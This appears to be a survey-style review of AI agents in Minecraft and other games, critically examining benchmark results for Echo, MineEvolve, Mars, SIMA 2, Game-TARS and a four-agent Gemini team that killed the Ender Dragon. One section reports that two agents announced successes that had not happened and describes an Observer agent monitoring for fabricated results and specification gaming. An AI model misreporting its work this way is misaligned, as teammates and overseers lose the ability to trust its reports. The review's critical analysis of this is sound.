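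Li and colleagues compared Echo with Voyager, JARVIS-1 and two other agents on 12 tasks, including making a bed, a full set of iron armour and a furnace. All the agents started without stored experience of the tasks. Averaging the published success rates over the 12 tasks gives these figures:

| Agent | First 10 episodes | First 30 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Voyager | 26% | 51% |
| JARVIS-1 | 45% | 76% |
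| Echo, with eight examples in the prompt | 48% | 82% |

Echo also unlocked the same number of items 1.3 to 1.7 times faster than the other agents, often several similar ones in a burst. It learned slowly at first, which makes sense because it needs a few successes before it can draw analogies between them.

Echo's lead over JARVIS-1 on the 12 tasks is small. Every score is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per task. If so, Echo's 92.5% on the bed task is two more successes than JARVIS-1's 87.5%. The study's text describes Echo as falling short of JARVIS-1's best results on tasks that require substitute items, but its table lists higher scores for Echo on all three. With only one example in the prompt, Echo averaged 70% over 30 episodes, which is below JARVIS-1.

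A more basic problem with the pickaxe example is that the language model has almost certainly read that a stone pickaxe takes stone and sticks, so it could have produced the right plan from memory without noticing any similarity between stone and planks. Minecraft's recipes are also very regular, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that transfer in the real world is unlikely to be as simple.

### MineEvolve: learning from failure

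*MineEvolve* (2026) presents an agent that stores two kinds of written knowledge, skills and remedies. A skill describes a sequence of steps that worked, when to use it, and how to check the result. A remedy describes a failure and what to do about it. For example, if crafting a tool fails because there is no crafting table, the remedy is to make and place one before trying again.

To write a useful remedy, the agent has to notice that it is stuck, even when nothing has produced an error. It does this with a progress score for each subgoal:

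$$p = \lambda_x\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon_x+\mathrm{Var}(x)} + \lambda_v\frac{\|\Delta v\|_1}{\epsilon_v+\|\Delta v\|_1} + \lambda_g\,p^{\text{goal}}$$

Var(*x*) measures how much the character's position varied, ‖Δ*v*‖₁ counts the items it gained or lost, and *p*<sup>goal</sup> measures progress specific to the task, such as smelting. The λs are weights. The εs keep the first two fractions below 1, so that walking far or collecting many items can't dominate the score. If ε<sub>v</sub> were 1, gaining one log would give a fraction of 1/2 and gaining nine would give 9/10.

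The agent applies a remedy when a low score on an unfinished subgoal indicates that it is stuck, or when it fails repeatedly. In one case, the character kept moving around near a tree without collecting wood, and the remedy was to break the dirt block in its way. The agent keeps the completed part of its plan and rewrites only the rest.

The researchers tested the design on 70 MCU tasks, each starting with an empty inventory. They re-ran several earlier agents on the same tasks, with five different language models as planners. These are the success rates, in per cent, with GPT-5.5:

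| Agent | Wooden tasks | Iron tasks | Diamond tasks | All 70 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DEPS | 86.4 | 20.3 | 3.7 | 31.7 |
| JARVIS-1 | 94.2 | 38.4 | 10.3 | 44.0 |
| Optimus-1 | 98.6 | 49.3 | 15.3 | 48.9 |
| Optimus-2 | 99.2 | 56.2 | 14.7 | 51.7 |
| MineEvolve | 99.2 | 60.1 | 18.9 | 54.9 |

Optimus-2 uses its own learned controller, while the others use STEVE-1. On its own, without a language model, STEVE-1 completed 7.3% of the tasks. Planning clearly helps, and so does memory. The choice of planner mattered less than either, since MineEvolve's overall score ranged only from 48.4% with GLM-4.7 to 54.9% with GPT-5.5.

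These figures suggest that remembering recipes is only a small part of the job for an agent with a learned controller, which complicates the criticism that such agents merely recall Minecraft. GPT-5.5 surely knows how to make a diamond pickaxe, yet the best agent built on it completed fewer than one in five diamond tasks. *MineEvolve* attributes many failures to blocked paths, trouble with menus and missing tools rather than to misunderstanding the goal.

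A further experiment shows that experience can help with harder tasks. The researchers built four stores of knowledge and tested each on diamond tasks, using the same planner and controller:

- With an empty store, the agent succeeded 2.9% of the time.
- With knowledge from diamond tasks only, it succeeded 13.9% of the time.
- With knowledge from easier tasks only, it succeeded 16.4% of the time.
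- With knowledge from both, it succeeded 17.6% of the time.

The language model could recall the same facts in all four cases, so recall can't explain the rise from 2.9% to 16.4%. Skills and remedies from easier tasks carried over to diamond tasks. The evidence that easier tasks are a better source than diamond tasks is weaker, because reliably distinguishing 13.9% from 16.4% would take around 3,200 independent attempts with each store.

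The experience also helped on hard tasks that the researchers had held out. They froze the store before testing, and the average success rate rose from 25.1% with no experience to 35.0% with experience from 400 episodes. The rate reached only 29.6% with ordinary written reflections in place of skills and remedies.

All of these results show transfer with the game's rules unchanged, as with Voyager and Echo. An agent that learned to place a crafting table before making an iron pickaxe could do the same before making a diamond one. The Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed the dragon in 2026 also played with the recipes that the guides describe.

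### Mars: when common knowledge misleads

Researchers can separate recall from learning more sharply by making the remembered facts wrong. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with Crafter, the two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. In its altered worlds, cows may attack, lava may be harmless, eating a zombie may restore health, mining stone may produce diamonds, and building a table may require diamonds.

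The changes fall into three groups: the terrain, the rules of survival, and what each task requires. The researchers tested seven worlds, of which three had one group of changes, three had two, and one had all three. A program checked that every achievement was still possible, for example by ruling out a world where getting wood requires a wooden pickaxe. Some ordinary knowledge remained useful because the researchers did not change the raw materials used for tools.

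Four agents based on GPT-4 played from written descriptions of the screen. Two of them, ReAct and Reflexion, could use only a limited stretch of recent play. The third had a skill library modelled on those of Voyager and JARVIS-1. The fourth had both a skill library and a rule library. After each subgoal, GPT-4 reviewed what had happened and wrote rules that might explain it, such as "mining stone yields diamond", and the agent used these rules in later plans. The two agents with libraries had five episodes to learn.

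All the agents in the main comparison scored lower in the altered worlds than in ordinary Crafter, and the size of the drop depended on the kind and number of changes. Adding the rule library improved performance, which suggests that a collection of successful plans is not enough when the agent misunderstands how the world works.

Misleading knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Tang and colleagues also trained PPO and DreamerV3 from scratch in each world, and these agents did worse in the altered worlds too. A network trained from scratch hasn't previously learned that cows are harmless, so the altered worlds may simply have been harder. Comparing how far each kind of agent's scores fell is therefore more informative than looking at the language models' drop alone.

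These tests used a January 2024 version of GPT-4, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. GPT-5.5 and the other recent planners in MineEvolve might be much better at working out altered rules, but all 70 of their tasks used the standard rules.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that a different agent design could do considerably better on Mars. Before acting, the agent uses a language model to predict whether an action will succeed, then compares the prediction with what happens. For example, the model might predict from ordinary knowledge that a stone pickaxe will mine some ore, when the altered world requires an iron one. After the attempt fails, the language model searches recent play for a rule that would explain the failure and writes it as a short Python function. The function can then reject the same mistake during planning and suggest an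 alternative.

The agent also records which items each product requires and where it has seen things. To keep the collection of rules small, it chooses at most *l* of them by solving

$$\mathcal{R}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{R}\subseteq\mathcal{R}^{\text{code}},\;|\mathcal{R}|\le l}\;\left|\bigcup_{r\in\mathcal{R}} D(r)\right|$$

where *D*(*r*) is the set of wrong predictions that rule *r* would have corrected. The agent starts with the rule that corrects the most mistakes, then adds the one that corrects the most of those that remain, and so on. A rule that repeats what the language model already gets right corrects nothing and drops out. What is left is mostly a list of ways in which this world differs from the one the model expects.

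Zhou and colleagues report that the agent beat earlier methods on Mars by 16.1% to 51.6% in success rate and by at least 61.7% in score. The score combines the success rates *s* for the game's 22 achievements, in per cent:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

This formula rewards even a small chance of unlocking a hard achievement. With two achievements, an agent that always unlocks one and never the other scores about 9, while an agent that unlocks each half the time scores 50. The gain in score can therefore be much larger than the gain in the share of achievements unlocked.

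This is better evidence of learning than obtaining a diamond in ordinary Minecraft, because the agent had to correct its language model's predictions. But many of the rules it wrote in one altered world would be wrong in the next. The procedure for finding rules carries over, although the agent has to make new mistakes in each world before the procedure can find any.

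## Single long runs: finishing Minecraft

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported a win by four Gemini 4 Argon agents, which played by the standard rules, unlike the agents in Mars. The task was difficult because of its length, since killing the Ender Dragon takes thousands of steps that depend on one another. Fan's group had named it as one of MineDojo's most ambitious goals in 2022. After DreamerV3 found diamonds, Jeff Clune, who worked on Video PreTraining, told Scientific American that the dragon was an even bigger target for AI.

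The agents killed the Ender Dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs, 229 chat messages and 605 deaths. Like a case report in medicine, this single run shows that the result is possible and how it happened once, in detail.

### Four agents and one paragraph about the game

Each player was a copy of the same general-purpose coding agent, running on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's latest large language model. The agents played through Mineflayer. The game kept running while they were thinking, and each character had a program running only about 40% of the time.

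Faldor and colleagues told the agents that they were a team of four and gave them one paragraph about the game. It set the goal of defeating the dragon by any means within the rules of Survival mode and let the agents decide how to share the work. The agents also had general instructions, the same for any environment, to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. Some of their good habits in the run therefore came partly from these instructions.

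Like other coding agents, these agents could search the web. None of their programs or chat messages referred to a web source, which suggests that they did not look up a guide. However, an agent could have searched without mentioning it.

### From the first village to the stronghold

Ten minutes into the run, the agent playing as janesick suggested in the chat how to split the work. Within a minute, auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!" Gyldenia then looked for food, beds and flint, while the fourth agent, bulicame, dug for diamonds. Janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether, which the team lit after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

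Progress in the Nether was much slower. The team needed pearls from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport towards anyone who looks at them. Three of the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for an Enderman to enter, and let the creatures come to them. After five and a half hours the team had 15 pearls. Bringing blaze powder home took more than six hours, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying 12 units of it.

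The team had its first Eye of Ender after 10 hours and 43 minutes and now had to find the stronghold. It was 1.3 km from the village, beyond the loaded part of the map that Mineflayer can read. Janesick threw two Eyes from different places. Its program recorded each Eye's position every 50 milliseconds to get the direction of flight, then calculated where the two lines crossed. If the throws start at *P*₁ and *P*₂ and fly in directions *u*₁ and *u*₂, the lines cross at

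$$P_1 + t_1u_1, \qquad t_1 = \frac{(P_2-P_1)\times u_2}{u_1\times u_2}, \qquad a\times b = a_xb_z - a_zb_x$$

where *x* and *z* are the two horizontal coordinates. The denominator is close to zero when the throws are nearly parallel, and then a tiny error in direction moves the answer a long way. One throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and flew in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The crossing point was 1,280 blocks along that line, at (432, −1376). The portal room turned out to be at (463, −1406), 43 metres away.

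Both coordinates of the crossing point are multiples of 16, the width of the chunks in which Minecraft generates its map. The program may therefore have found the exact point that the Eyes fly towards, with the portal room elsewhere in the same stronghold. Human players use the same method, so the agent probably didn't invent it, but it did have to write working code for it.

On the way to the stronghold, auratian drowned eight metres from bulicame while carrying all twelve Eyes. Auratian and janesick each told bulicame exactly where the Eyes were and when they would vanish, and bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. The team lit the portal 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run and entered the End about 15 minutes later.

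### Nearly 14 hours in the End

The agents spent half of the run on the dragon, which killed them 69 times. Between attempts they read the dragon's internal state from the game and wrote down rules, such as approaching only while it was perched. Sometimes the dragon got stuck, and everyone had to leave the End to reset it. The agents left by jumping into the void, since a character that dies returns to its bed. All four jumped within six minutes of each other, 17 and a half hours into the run. The total of 605 deaths, about one every 11 minutes for each character, therefore includes some deliberate ones.

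The larger problem was the healing crystals on the obsidian pillars. Auratian pointed them out about 21 hours into the run, seven or eight hours after the team had entered the End. It also worked out how to destroy them without a pickaxe: stack dirt to climb beside each pillar, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes later, when bulicame struck the final blow with 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

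The delay is surprising. Human players typically destroy the crystals before attacking the dragon, as GamesRadar+'s *2 billion years of Minecraft running in a simulation* mentions in passing. The model's training data almost certainly included that advice many times, but this evidently did not ensure that the agents would use it when it mattered.

### False reports and the Observer

Twice, an agent told the team about a success that had not happened. In one case, auratian's program announced a success without first checking the outcome, and auratian withdrew the message two minutes later, blaming "an unguarded script branch". In the other, one second after burning to death, janesick reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

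Both messages were more likely the result of careless programming than an attempt to deceive. They still matter because the other agents planned around what they read in the chat. Faldor and colleagues present the corrections as a sign of good teamwork, which is fair, but we can't tell from two corrected reports how many other false ones went unnoticed.

A fifth copy of the coding agent, the Observer, watched the session without playing. Its job was to check the players' claims against the record and to report fabricated results or specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way its designers did not intend. It could step in only if part of the environment, such as a tool, broke. The Observer flagged no specification gaming, and the researchers found none in the sample of logs they reviewed.

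The Observer ran on the same model as the players, so it could have missed the same things they did. The server log is stronger evidence of the win. It records bulicame earning the achievement for killing the dragon, and none of the 2,783 programs used a server command.

### What the agents were given and what they made

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had help. Mineflayer gave them a route planner and data on blocks behind solid rock, and they could draw on the model's prior knowledge of the game. They could also read the dragon's internal state, some of which human players cannot see. They played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player.

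In the EviCraft experiments, the stronger models reached a diamond roughly twice as often when they knew what lay behind the rock. The diamonds the Gemini team found within two hours are therefore weak evidence that it can search. Finding the stronghold is better evidence, because it lay far outside the loaded map.

The agents wrote the rest of their tools themselves, including 42 helper functions that stayed available between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a function with the fix appears in 655 programs across all four agents. Another helper, which stopped leftover code from programs that had run out of time, appears in 1,519 programs. The helpers served much the same purpose as Voyager's skill library, but Voyager's designers built that library into the agent, whereas these agents had only a general instruction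 to make reusable tools.

Experience from early in the run clearly helped later on. The run also involved some transfer from outside the game, since a coding agent not built for Minecraft used its programming ability there. But the map was the only new part of the game. Faldor and colleagues describe the run as a test of whether an agent can turn what it knows about Minecraft into working programs and teamwork for more than a day.

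By the time they won, the four players had processed about 1.35 billion input tokens (words or pieces of words) and generated 16 million. At Google's introductory prices, this would cost about $520. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* notes that those prices end on 30 November, after which the same usage would cost twice as much. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* gives the final cost as $810, but that also covers the Observer and another day of activity after the dragon died.

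### Two earlier dragon kills

Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first time AI agents had completed Minecraft on their own from start to finish. The claim covers only agents that used the standard Mineflayer library alone, played on a map nobody had scouted, and had no game-specific tools written by people. Two community projects had already killed the dragon in September 2026 with more help.

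The first, by a developer known as AI Bengineering, used a single agent that ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and could call 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent made 388 tool calls and died once.

In the second, the engineer Ronak Malde divided the work between two models. ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐 「考えるAstra」と「即断するJev」の分業が面白い* (2026) explains that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the goals, while a fast model called Jev picked each action from a list, such as digging, crafting or attacking, and Mineflayer carried it out. Astra revised its plan in the background so the character could keep moving. The character killed the dragon with beds, which explode when a player tries to sleep in the End.

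| | Gemini 4 Argon team | Claude Opus 5 agent | GPT-6 Astra with Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Four | One | One |
| Difficulty | Easy | Normal | Peaceful |
| Map | Random | Not stated | Chosen in advance, with a known route |
| Ready-made help | Mineflayer and a route planner | 37 high-level tools | Known coordinates, a list of actions, Mineflayer |
| Time | 27 h 14 min | 3 h 56 min | 8 min 43 s |
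| Cost of the models | About $520 | About $93 | About $1 |

The fastest run is the weakest evidence of transfer, even to a new map, because the agent started with the route and coordinates. Peaceful mode also removes most of the monsters that killed the Gemini agents. Minecraft speedrunners already treat such runs as different events, and their rulebook, *rules v2*, has separate categories for fixed and random maps, Peaceful mode and teams of different sizes.

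The Claude agent won about seven times faster than the Gemini team, on a harder setting and with one death instead of 605. Its 37 tools probably helped, because they handled many of the small problems that the Gemini agents had to solve by writing code. The two runs also differed in the model and the number of players, and perhaps in how favourable the map was. Nobody has published a run of the Claude agent without its tools, or of the Gemini team with them, so how much the tools contributed is unknown.

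### One win and 48 failed attempts

The Gemini win came on the researchers' first launch, which makes it stronger evidence than the best of many attempts. Even so, a setup with only a 10% chance of winning could still win on its first launch, and a failed first launch would have been much less likely to lead to a paper. Without comparison runs, such as one with a single agent or one without the shared memory, we also can't tell which parts of the setup mattered.

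Comparisons like these need a measure of partial progress, because an agent that dies beside the dragon has done far better than one that never finds iron. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the route to the dragon into 24 milestones and counts how many an agent reaches. Its agents receive images of the game and issue low-level actions such as attacking or turning the camera, with help from general routines and a text summary of their position and inventory.

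The study tests a memory system called MFM, which saves the images, actions and outcomes of everything the agent does, along with a searchable text index of where and when each thing happened. The agent can search the index and return to the original image. In one run, an agent noted a pale animal on a hillside, possibly a sheep. When it later enlarged the stored image, it found that the animal was a wolf. The agent also keeps its own notes and plans, and saves programs that have worked.

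Su's group compared MFM with agents that had no lasting memory and with two earlier memory systems. PRO-LONG keeps a text log, and VISTA keeps old images but has no searchable index. These are the average numbers of milestones reached, with three runs in each cell:

| Model | No lasting memory | PRO-LONG | VISTA | MFM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
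| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 16.0 |

None of the study's 48 attempts at the dragon, including those in the experiments below, succeeded. The best runs reached the Nether and collected some of its rock, but did not kill a blaze. The conditions were very different from those of the Gemini win. Each run had 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play, and a proficient human player would need most of that time just to make a diamond pickaxe. Death also set the agent back much further, because it reset the agent's inventory and undid its changes to the world, whereas the Gemini team's chests, bridges and portals were still there after each of its deaths.

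The comparison between memory systems is more informative than the lack of wins. With the same model, world and time limit, GPT-6 Astra got more than twice as far with MFM as with no lasting memory. It is less clear which part of MFM caused the improvement. When Su's group removed any one of the stored images, the index or the periodic updating of notes, the score fell from 16.0 to between 9.0 and 9.7. That is lower than either of the simpler systems scored, which would be strange if each part independently added a few milestones. The parts may depend heavily on one another, but with only three runs per version it is hard to be sure.

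Su and colleagues also tested whether a memory helps with new tasks. They gave new agents none, some or all of the memory of an agent that had already explored the same world, then asked them to mine iron, diamond or gold. The new agents succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts with no memory and 11 of 12 with all of it. But agents whose memory ended before the earlier agent had found the ore did no better than agents with none. The memory helped by giving the ore's location, which would be useless on another map.

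Saved programs are a more promising way to carry skill to a new task. Installing the programs from an earlier task cut the average number of steps needed to make an iron shield from 2,422 to 1,705, and to cook meat from 640 to 476. It saved only 7% when the agent had to climb out of a sealed hole by digging upwards. The agents completed all three tasks with or without the programs, so the programs made them faster at things they could already do.

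## One agent tested in games it was not trained on

An agent that plays Minecraft well may have learned things that would help in any game, or only things that work in Minecraft. To find out, researchers can train one network on many games and then test it in a game they left out.

### Gato and SIMA 1

In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a network that Luo and colleagues describe as a single policy for Atari games, robotics and language. Its designers converted all the data into sequences of tokens and trained the network to predict the next token. However, *Game-TARS* (2025) points out that each domain still needed its own way of encoding actions. Gato showed that one set of weights can hold many skills, but using those skills in an unfamiliar game is harder.

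SIMA 1, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, played every game using the screen image as input and a keyboard and mouse as controls. It followed hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire". To measure transfer, DeepMind left out one game at a time, trained an agent on the rest, and compared it with a specialist trained only on the omitted game. On average, the agent did nearly as well as the specialist in the game it had never played.

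That result was promising, but the specialists were a weak baseline. An agent trained on all the games, including the test game, clearly beat them. The SIMA Team later acknowledged that SIMA 1 often handled new situations and instructions poorly.

### How DeepMind trained SIMA 2

SIMA 2, from December 2025, is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a general model pretrained on images and text. It was then trained to output actions as well, which makes it a vision-language-action model. Its input is screen frames, an instruction, and a record of recent frames and its own recent text. It outputs text, which a program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements.

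The agent produces words and actions in one stream, so it can write a line of reasoning before it moves. When a user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote that this meant the red house down the street, then walked there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although its gameplay data contained only English. SIMA 1 could not have done this, because it had learned all its vocabulary from descriptions of gameplay.

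The team trained SIMA 2 on three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim. Most of the gameplay data came from people. In some recordings, one person played freely and described their actions afterwards. In others, one person watched and gave instructions while another carried them out, so each instruction prompted the actions that followed.

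People don't write down their reasoning as they play, so the team had Gemini Pro, a larger model, add reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings. This synthetic text connects instructions to the key presses that carry them out, but it is a plausible account rather than a record of the player's thoughts. The team also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the agent would keep its other abilities.

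Finally, the team trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved starting point, an instruction and an automatic check. They removed tasks that a person could not finish in the time allowed. This stage used only the training games. In those games, the finished agent succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced players, though it still lagged in combat and gathering resources.

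### SIMA 2 in Minecraft and ASKA

The team kept Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, out of training for its main tests of transfer. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of the 50 types tested. It collected coal, cobblestone and logs, and fought zombies and skeletons. SIMA 1 completed tasks from only two types, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

A score of 26 out of 50 is easy to misread as a success rate of 52%. The count apparently includes any type that the agent completed at least once in its 15 attempts. If the agent has a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

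$$1-(1-p)^{15}$$

If *p* is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 54%, so an agent with that success rate on every task would be expected to complete about 27 of the 50 types at least once. SIMA 2 probably did some tasks quite reliably and others never, but we can't tell from the count alone. The SIMA Team reports only that the agent's average success rate was more than 10% (apparently percentage points) above SIMA 1's in each held-out game.

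People new to these two games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. These rates cover only part of the test, so the 19% is not comparable with the agent's 26 out of 50.

The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing the game for the first time, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, and the agent because it explored badly, so a longer time limit might help people much more than it would help the agent. Their starting knowledge also differed, since the people had notes on the controls and basic mechanics, while the agent had everything Gemini had learned about Minecraft from the internet.

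ASKA is the cleaner test because it is newer and far less has been written about it. SIMA 1 could do little there beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. When told to find a campfire, SIMA 2 looked around, noticed something in the distance that might be one, and walked over to check. It could also use menus it had never seen by reading the button labels.

ASKA is similar to the games SIMA 2 was trained on. Valheim, for example, is also about Vikings who gather wood, craft tools, build shelters and fight. Success in ASKA is good evidence that the agent can use these skills in a game with a different look and different menus, but weaker evidence that it can play a game that works in an unfamiliar way.

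The team tested SIMA 2 in a less familiar game, The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up slime with a suction tool. No training game had such a tool, but SIMA 2 worked out from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it had to hold down the left mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game with a person giving it one instruction after another, so it had to work out how to carry out each step but not what to do next.

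### What game training added and what it cost

SIMA 2's ability to control a character came from training on play. Gemini has seen a great deal of material about games, but that was not enough. When the SIMA Team ran untuned Gemini models on the automatically scored tasks in the training games, Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts.

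These figures are for games that SIMA 2 had practised, so they don't show how much that practice helped in ASKA or Minecraft. The comparison with SIMA 1 doesn't show this either, because the two agents differ in their base model, their data and their use of reinforcement learning. Untuned Gemini's scores on the held-out games would help show the effect of the practice.

The team also measured what the model lost. The table gives the change in score on three tests outside gaming, as a percentage of the original model's score:

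| Test | After supervised training on the mixed data | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---:|---:|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The paper calls this "only a minor regression". That is fair compared with total forgetting, since other researchers have found that training only on actions can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. But it is harder to accept for an agent whose main advantage is keeping its base model's reasoning.

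The 19.5% relative loss on GPQA, the science benchmark, may understate the decline, because guessing on its four-option questions scores 25%. If the original model had scored 65%, a figure invented for illustration, the loss would leave it at about 52%. Its lead over guessing would then shrink from 40 points to 27, or by about a third. The paper doesn't give the original scores, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

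The paper also says that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss, although two of the three scores fell again. The rise in the mathematics score could be partly luck, because an AIME exam has only 15 questions.

One way around the problem is to leave the difficult reasoning to another model. The team had Gemini Pro periodically process the recent video and give SIMA 2 its next instruction in words. Together, the two models followed a complicated diagram for building a campfire, gathering the materials and then finding the right menu. The team can later swap in a better planner without retraining SIMA 2.

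### Game-TARS: the same three actions in 500 games

The Chinese technology company ByteDance built Game-TARS around three basic actions: moving the mouse by a given distance, clicking a mouse button, and pressing one or more keys. Nearly every computer game accepts these inputs, so recordings from very different games can go into one training set without conversion.

The same key can do different things in different games. To keep the agent from assuming that each key always does the same thing, the researchers randomly changed the keys in the recordings and described the change in the prompt. If the prompt assigned forward movement to X, for example, the agent had to press X where the player had pressed W. The researchers also scaled the mouse movements at random, because a movement that turns the view slightly in one game may spin it around in another. The agent has to work out the right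 scale from the effects of its own earlier movements.

Players also repeat themselves a lot. More than 90% of recorded actions are the same as the one before, so a network can predict most of them just by copying its last action. *Game-TARS* counters this by giving repeated actions less weight in training:

$$\omega_t = \gamma^{\,k_t-1}, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here *k* is the number of steps in a row for which the action has stayed the same. If a player holds a key for five steps, those steps count for 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

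With this weighting, the network's overall accuracy at predicting recorded actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on actions that differed from the previous one rose from 12% to 39%. Its success rate in Minecraft combat also rose, from 14.5% to 22.2%, so overall prediction accuracy can be a misleading measure of skill.

The full training set includes over 20,000 hours of play from more than 500 games, general images and text, and records of agents doing programming, research and office tasks. Minecraft was among the games, so the agent's Minecraft scores measure performance on new tasks in a game it had trained on. On more than 800 tasks from the MCU collection, a version called Game-TARS-mini succeeded 72% of the time in exploring and gathering, 55% in crafting and other menu tasks, and 66% in combat. The best earlier agents scored 42%, 37% and 32%.

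In another experiment, adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding general images and text, along with records of other computer work, raised it to 72%. This suggests that training on data from outside Minecraft helps the agent play it. However, the extra data also meant much more training, and the researchers did not compare it with an equal amount of additional Minecraft play.

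*Game-TARS* tested its agent on four short browser games outside the training set, involving racing, jumping, running and flying. Game-TARS-mini outscored people new to the games at jumping and flying, and the paper describes its results as near-human or better in most of the four. The comparison used the agent's best score from at least five runs and the best score among at least four people. An agent with a 20% chance of reaching a given score in one run has a 67% chance of reaching it at least once in five, so best scores are weak evidence of how reliably it plays.

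Game-TARS also beat GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nearly all the maps in ViZDoom, a test based on the 1990s shooter Doom. It peeked around corners and dodged projectiles, tactics that also work in the other shooting games it had trained on. The general models had no comparable training in fast keyboard control, so their losses mainly confirm the earlier evidence from untuned Gemini's low scores.

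A different study of browser games, which Luo and colleagues summarise, gives clearer counts. Researchers wrote rule-based programs to play two or three games, trained a small model to imitate them, and tested it in two other games. The model completed an initial task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with 19 and 12 for the best competing methods. No method could complete a second task, because it required more than the 100 steps allowed. The new model was well ahead on partial progress towards that task in one game and slightly behind in the other. A little training on related games can evidently help, even without a huge training set, but how much it helps varies from game to game.

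### Lumine: hours of play in closely related games

ByteDance researchers also trained an agent in depth on one game, the large role-playing game Genshin Impact. The agent, described in *Lumine* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), learned from about 1,700 hours of human play. It looks at the screen five times a second, produces up to 30 keyboard and mouse actions a second, and writes out its reasoning only when it needs to. It completed the five-hour storyline of the game's first region in about the time people take.

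Without further training, Lumine then completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours. These tests were much longer than SIMA 2's, and the agent had to handle travel, fights, menus and conversations throughout. No other result here shows such sustained play in a game the agent had not practised.

However, the games are similar. Wuthering Waves resembles Genshin Impact in its movement, combat and missions. Honkai: Star Rail comes from Genshin Impact's developer and has similar menus, though its fights are turn-based. All three use markers to show the player where to go next. An agent that has learned to follow these markers can already do much of what the story requires. It would probably do much worse in Minecraft, where the player has to decide what to do.

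### Does playing many games cost precision?

Tang and colleagues write in their paper on HiSTEVE, an agent trained for Minecraft, that policies trained on several games often lose precise control and become less reliable at long tasks. They cite SIMA 1 and NitroGen among their examples, but they make this claim in their review of earlier work and did not test it.

They did test for a similar conflict inside Minecraft, where the mouse works differently in menus than in ordinary play. During training, each batch of examples pushes the network's weights in some direction, called the gradient. If menu play and ordinary play push in different directions, learning one can undo part of the other. Tang's group measured this using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed:

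$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_{\text{menu}} + c_{\text{ordinary}}\right) - c_{\text{cross}}$$

The first two similarities compare batches of the same kind of play, and *c*<sub>cross</sub> compares a batch of menu play with a batch of ordinary play. A positive Δ means the two kinds of play differ more than random differences between batches would explain. Δ averaged 0.20 and barely fell over 30,000 training steps.

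The researchers then gave the network separate mouse actions for menus and ordinary play, and separate settings for how strongly it scales its internal signals in each. Almost everything else stayed shared. Success on a set of short Minecraft tasks rose from 41.1% to 80.7%, with large gains in both menus and ordinary play, so sharing everything had clearly hurt this network.

It would be reasonable to expect worse interference from 500 games with different controls, but Game-TARS's results suggest otherwise. Both studies report success rates for the same three categories of Minecraft task, and both tested an older agent, JARVIS-VLA. It scored almost the same in each, so the two tests are probably of similar difficulty. These are the success rates in per cent:

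| Agent | Gameplay it trained on | Exploring and gathering | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JARVIS-VLA, in the *Game-TARS* test | Minecraft | 30.0 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| JARVIS-VLA, in the test by Tang and colleagues | Minecraft | 31.0 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| HiSTEVE | Minecraft | 46.0 | 27.2 | 39.0 |
| Game-TARS, 7-billion-weight version | Many games | 50.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
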